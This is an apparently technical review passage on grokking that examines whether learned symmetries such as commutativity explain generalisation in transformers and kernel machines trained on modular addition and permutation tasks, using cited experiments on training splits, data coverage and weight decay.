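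Yildirim describes the sphere as aligned with the symmetry of modular arithmetic, and tests this on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, where the order of composition matters. Eight of ten ordinary networks generalised, after an average of about 40,000 epochs. All twenty networks with the sphere memorised their training sets but did not generalise within 100,000 epochs, so the sphere does not speed up generalisation on every task.

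Symmetry isn't necessarily the reason for the difference. A limit on the length of vectors doesn't impose a + b = b + a or any other identity of addition. A sphere isn't an obviously bad shape for S5 either, because the 4 × 4 matrices that networks use for this group can all be rotations and reflections. Such matrices have equal length when written as lists of 16 numbers, so they also lie on a sphere. Yildirim also used a higher learning rate for S5 than for addition, because no network had solved S5 at the lower rates. The failure could come from difficulty training on the sphere at that rate, or from the limit on the logits.

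Equal attention looks like a more direct test of commutativity. All ten ordinary networks with equal attention learned addition perfectly, and Yildirim reports no plateau before test accuracy rose. These runs also used a different AdamW setting from the ones with learned attention, which weakens the comparison. Yildirim's explanation is that equal weights force the network to ignore the order of its inputs.

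The S5 control contradicts this explanation. Only 840 of the 14,400 pairs of permutations give the same result in both orders. A network that ignored order could get at most one of the two orders right for every other pair, limiting its accuracy to about 53% over the whole table. Yet ordinary networks with equal attention reached more than 99% test accuracy on S5, though no faster than with learned attention. They must have been able to distinguish the two orders, perhaps because a transformer adds information about position to each input before the attention step. If the networks for addition could also do this, equal attention simplified their task, but they still had to learn that a + b equals b + a.

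## Experiments in which the symmetry is present and the network fails to generalise

Hwang and Park suggest that networks learn commutativity and associativity from examples in the training data. If so, networks should generalise more easily when the training set contains more of these examples.

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network grokked when they chose the half at random. They then split the table so that (a, b) and (b, a) were either both in the training set or both in the test set, still training on half of the table and changing nothing else. They trained networks with ten random seeds and different splits for 150,000 epochs each. Test accuracy stayed low and test loss did not fall.

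### More examples of the symmetry, but no generalisation

It is possible to work out how many examples of each law these training sets contain. An example of commutativity is a pair together with its swap. An example of associativity consists of four sums: a + b, b + c, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). The expected numbers are:

| Training set | Examples of commutativity | Examples of associativity | Result |
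|---|---|---|---|
| **Random half, p = 97** | 1,160 | 57,000 | grokked |
| **Symmetric half, p = 97** | 2,330 | 59,000 | did not grok |
| **Random 30%, p = 113 (Hwang and Park)** | 570 | 12,000 | grokked |

Of the three training sets, the symmetric half is the only one on which the networks failed to generalise, even though it has twice as many examples of commutativity as the random half and four times as many as Hwang and Park's training set. It also has slightly more examples of associativity than the random half.

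The symmetric half also contains enough information to determine the test answers. A network that has memorised this half and obeys associativity can derive a typical missing sum from training sums in about twelve different ways. If it obeyed associativity on all pairs, it would have answered almost the whole test set correctly. The networks in these ten runs therefore didn't obey associativity on all pairs, despite the 59,000 examples.

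### Symmetry in the data and in the predictions

A symmetry can hold in the training data, in the network's predictions on training pairs, or in its predictions on all pairs. For commutativity, the training data are symmetric if they contain b + a whenever they contain a + b, which the experimenter decides before training starts. Predictions on the training pairs are symmetric if the network gives the same answer to both orders of every pair it has trained on. Predictions on all pairs are symmetric if it also does this for the test pairs.

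A network that memorises a symmetric training set makes symmetric predictions on the training pairs. The abelian test in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* uses training pairs, so a network trained on the symmetric half would pass it completely once it had memorised its examples, and would keep passing for the rest of a run in which it never generalised.

Hwang and Park's account requires the network to be symmetric on pairs outside the training set as well as inside it, because test accuracy depends on the pairs outside. Tian and colleagues did not measure symmetry violation, so we don't know whether their networks treated the two orders of a test pair alike. Low test accuracy doesn't show that they failed to. A commutative network that had memorised a random half of the pairs would have a test accuracy of about 50%. But when the training set is the symmetric half, no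 test pair has its swap in the training set, so a perfectly commutative network could still score only about 1%, the same as guessing.

The experiment therefore counts against the idea that examples of a symmetry in the data are enough to teach it. The networks' predictions never had all of the task's symmetries, so the experiment does not test whether a network generalises once its predictions have them all.

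The symmetric split would suit Kvinge and colleagues' test of commutativity well. The test measures how often a network gives the same answer to both orders of a test pair. Every test pair with two different numbers has its swap in the test set, and since the network gets nearly all of them wrong, correct answers can't produce much agreement. Agreement well above the rate for pairs that have the same sum but aren't swaps of each other would mean that the network had learned commutativity without generalising. That would be a problem for Hwang and Park's claim about timing, if learning commutativity counts as acquiring a symmetry. If agreement were no higher, the network would have failed to learn commutativity from more than 2,300 examples, which would be a problem for their explanation of how networks learn symmetries.

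Tian and colleagues also looked for other signs of progress in the failed runs. Some frequencies were stronger than others in the weights between the neurons and the logits, though much less clearly than after grokking. A progress measure based on those frequencies would have shown slight progress in a network whose test accuracy was not improving.

Making all of a network's predictions commutative doesn't prevent memorisation either. The fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) begin by adding the two embeddings, so they are commutative from the start, but they still memorised first when trained on 20% of the table for p = 97.

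### Counting distinct sums

Tian and colleagues explain the failure by how much information the training set contains. Anyone who knows that order doesn't matter learns nothing new from 8 + 3 = 11 after seeing 3 + 8 = 11. They therefore count a + b and b + a as one problem, and define coverage as the share of these problems that appear in the training set in at least one order.

For a random split with training fraction f, a sum of two different numbers is missing only if both orders are in the test set, which has a probability of (1 − f)². A sum of a number with itself has only one order, so it is missing with a probability of 1 − f. The formula they use is

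coverage = f/p + (1 − 1/p)(2f − f²).

For f = 0.5 and p = 97, the formula gives 74.7%. It weights each sum by its number of cells in the table; counting each distinct sum once gives 74.5%. The symmetric half covers only 50%, because whenever one order of a sum is missing from the training set, the other is missing too.

They also tried splits in between, in which only a share r of the swapped pairs stayed together. Half of those are in the training set, and every pair that they separated has one member there, so coverage is about r/2 + (1 − r), or 1 − r/2. Tian and colleagues write that grokking gradually reappears as r falls towards 70%, but the first complete case they report is at 60%:

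| Training set (p = 97) | Coverage | Complete grokking |
|---|---|---|
| **Random 50%** | 75% | yes |
| **Random 45%** | 69% | yes |
| **Random 40%** | 64% | no |
| **Half the table, 60% of swaps kept together** | 70% | yes |
| **Half the table, 70% of swaps kept together** | 65% | no |
| **Half the table, all swaps kept together** | 50% | no |

Two ways of changing the training set thus give nearly the same threshold, between about 65% and 70%. (The printed coverage for the split with 60% kept together is 68.0%, but the formula gives 69.8%, which makes the agreement slightly closer.) The similar thresholds are consistent with the earlier experiment with p = 61, in which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that swapped copies added almost nothing to a training set.

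This agreement is indirect evidence that the networks learned commutativity. If they had learned 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as unrelated facts, a swapped copy would have been as useful as any other training pair, and the symmetric half would have worked about as well as the random one. The networks that failed to generalise may therefore have been largely commutative.

### Why a random 30% was enough for Hwang and Park

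Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a random 29% of the table also covers about half of the distinct sums. Hwang and Park's networks grok when trained on 30% of the table for p = 113, which covers 51% of the distinct sums. In Tian and colleagues' setup, however, even a random 40% of the table was not enough for the network to generalise.

The modulus doesn't explain the difference, since Howe's ordinary networks generalised on 30% of the table for p = 97 in all ten runs. Longer training doesn't explain it either, since Hwang and Park trained for at most 100,000 epochs, while Tian and colleagues continued to 150,000.

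Weight decay is the most likely cause, because Hwang and Park used a weight decay of 1 and Tian and colleagues used none. If weight decay more than halves the data a network needs, as it did for permutations in Power and colleagues' experiments, it would lower a threshold of 40 to 45% to around 20%, well below Hwang and Park's 30%. Network size may also contribute. Tian and colleagues found that a smaller transformer generalised promptly under a wider range of settings, and Hwang and Park's transformer has one layer instead of two.

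Training length may still matter without weight decay, as in the million-step run on division. The symmetric half covers as much as a random 29% of the data would, 16 points below the 45% at which Tian and colleagues saw grokking. If the delay grew by 40% for each point of data removed, as it did for permutations, it would be about 200 times as long. This figure is only illustrative, because the rate comes from a different task with weight decay, but it shows how a network that was only slow could look permanently stuck after 150,000 epochs. The result they call "anti-grokking" may mean only that the network did not grok within the time allowed.

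The obvious check would be to repeat the symmetric split with a weight decay of 1. The closest existing evidence comes from Chou and colleagues, who used that weight decay with p = 113 and included only pairs with a > b. Their fully connected network adds the two embeddings, so its output and loss are the same for both orders. Adding the swap of every training pair would only have duplicated examples, so this network in effect trained on a symmetric split. The grokking runs used 50% of the distinct pairs for one of their two architectures and 60% for the other. Transformers also grokked when Park and colleagues added the swap of every training pair, which shows that a symmetric training set does not by itself prevent grokking.

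### Half of the addition table

Other experiments remove every example of commutativity from the data. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained a two-layer network that squares the inputs to its hidden neurons. For p = 53, the network grokked when trained on half of the full table. When they kept only one order of each pair and trained on half of what remained, test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but stopped at 85%. A third layer or a different activation function gave similar results.

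Removing one order also cut the training set from about 1,400 examples to about 715, so the lower accuracy could come from the missing symmetry or from having less data. Salah and Yevick tried to separate the two by raising p to 75, which restored the original number of examples. Test accuracy improved substantially but did not reach 100%. When they returned to p = 53 and trained on 80% of the reduced table, about 1,145 examples, the network generalised.

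Coverage fits these results better than the number of examples. The network did better with 1,145 examples that covered 80% of the distinct sums than with 1,425 that covered 50%, although the second task may also have been harder because its modulus was larger. Salah and Yevick then removed all pairs whose numbers differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8. This made no difference with the full table, but with the reduced table the network no longer grokked at a training fraction of 0.5, and at 0.8 its accuracy reached at most 98.4%.

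Their network uses separate weights for the first and second input, so nothing in its design makes it commutative. It was never given both orders of a sum, yet it got most test pairs right, and with more data it generalised. Examples of commutativity are therefore not necessary for generalisation, and the symmetric half shows that they are not sufficient either. The reduced table still contained examples of associativity, so the experiment doesn't test whether those are necessary.

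Some studies already count training data by unordered pairs. In the addition task of Liu and colleagues, i + j and j + i are one sample, so the numbers 0 to 9 give 55 samples instead of 100. Their threshold of about 40% is therefore a share of these 55 pairs. A random split of the full table would cover the same share with about 22% of its 100 cells. Published training fractions are comparable only if the studies count swapped pairs in the same way.

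### A kernel machine that learns only the swap

Tomàs and colleagues found a more extreme failure in the kernel machine that they used to study memorisation plus commutativity. The method, called a Recursive Feature Machine, has no layers of neurons. It repeats two steps, 60 times in most of their experiments:

1. Using the current feature matrix, which defines how similar two pairs are, it sets the influence of each training pair so that every training answer comes out exactly right.
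2. It measures how the predictions respond to small changes in the input, averages this over the training pairs, and uses the result to update the feature matrix.

At the start, the feature matrix treats all symbols as equally different. The machine reaches 100% test accuracy when trained on a random half of the table for p = 61.

They then trained the machine on every pair except the 61 doubles, such as 3 + 3. This training set contains 98% of the table and includes the swap of every pair in it. The machine got none of the doubles right. When they moved a single random pair from the training set to the test set, test accuracy rose to 98%, or about one error in 62 pairs. In a similar experiment with p = 53, they moved pairs together with their swaps, and test accuracy stayed near zero however many they moved.

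Adding some of the doubles to the training set didn't help the machine with the others. It failed even when only one pair of the whole table was missing. This happens because each pair is its own partner under exactly one of the task's p reflections, (a, b) → (b − k, a + k), the one with k = b − a. For example, (3, 5) is its own partner when k = 2. If only (3, 5) is missing, every other pair still has its partner in the training set, so the set is symmetric under that reflection. When two pairs were missing, the machine got them right unless both had the same b − a.

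Tomàs and colleagues did not measure symmetry violation either, but the design determines it for commutativity. The machine fits every training pair exactly, so its answers to (a, b) and (b, a) agree. Swapping the entries of a double (a, a) leaves it unchanged, so the commutativity violation is zero over the whole table. Test accuracy is also zero. Of these experiments, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that commutative predictions make a learner generalise.

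Associativity fails, but the failure would barely change an average over the table. With true inner sums, the test compares two pairs with the same sum. Only one pair in 61 is a double, so about 3% of the comparisons disagree. In Hwang and Park's setup, where the test set is 70% of the table, a 3% disagreement rate would mean a test accuracy of about 98%. A threshold for the average violation, chosen on random splits, could therefore classify this machine as having nearly solved the task. The largest violation on any single instance would show the failure.

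Coverage doesn't explain the result, because the training set without the doubles covers 97% of the distinct sums, and moving one pair to the test set leaves coverage unchanged when its swap is still in the training set. The transformers of Tian and colleagues behaved very differently. They still failed with 70% of the swaps kept together, which left about 1,400 training pairs without a partner in the training set. They seem to have had too few distinct sums, while the kernel machine had plenty but relied on the wrong regularity.

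The number of removals needed before the machine generalises also depends on the kernel, the formula that turns the feature matrix into a similarity. The jump from 0% to 98% after one removal came from a Gaussian kernel on addition. With a quadratic kernel, test accuracy was 62% after 100 removals and 91% after 200. On multiplication, the Gaussian kernel needed about 20 removals. Tomàs and colleagues have no proof that explains the pattern, and they warn that other models may behave differently on the same splits.

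### Generalisation as far as the learned symmetry reaches

The same experiments also provide some of the best support for the idea that learned symmetry determines generalisation. When Tomàs and colleagues withheld the doubles from training, the only prominent entries in the feature matrix linked each symbol to itself and to the same symbol in the other position. These are the entries of the matrices for two members of the invariance group, the transformation that changes nothing and the ordinary swap. When they instead withheld the pairs with b − a = k, the prominent entries linked each symbol a in the first position to a + k in the second, which corresponds to the reflection for that k. After training on a random half, the matrix had a regular pattern that included every offset between symbols.

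The machine learned a symmetry of addition in each case, but on the symmetric training sets it learned only one, and that symmetry linked each withheld pair only to itself.

Tomàs and colleagues also varied the machine's symmetry, repeating their memorisation-plus-commutativity experiment with each of the 29 reflections at p = 29, on both addition and subtraction. In every case, the machine got a test pair right exactly when that pair's partner was in the training set.

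They also withheld the 29 pairs (a, a + 10) from training. A machine with the usual starting matrix failed on all of them, because each is its own partner under the reflection with k = 10. A machine that started with the features for the ordinary swap got them all right, because the swap of each one, (a + 10, a), was in the training set. When they removed some of those swaps from the training set, the machine failed on exactly the test pairs whose swaps were missing, and when they removed all of the swaps, it failed on every test pair.

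These experiments changed the symmetry itself, and the unseen examples the machine got right changed as the theory predicts. This is better evidence that symmetry plays a causal role than the speed-ups from Hwang and Park's symmetry losses, because those losses may reveal test answers. But the experimenters put the symmetry into the features by hand, and the machine uses neither gradient descent nor weight decay. The results show that a learner with a given symmetry generalises to exactly those unseen examples that the symmetry connects to its training data. They leave open whether a neural network normally acquires its symmetries before it arranges its embeddings in a circle.
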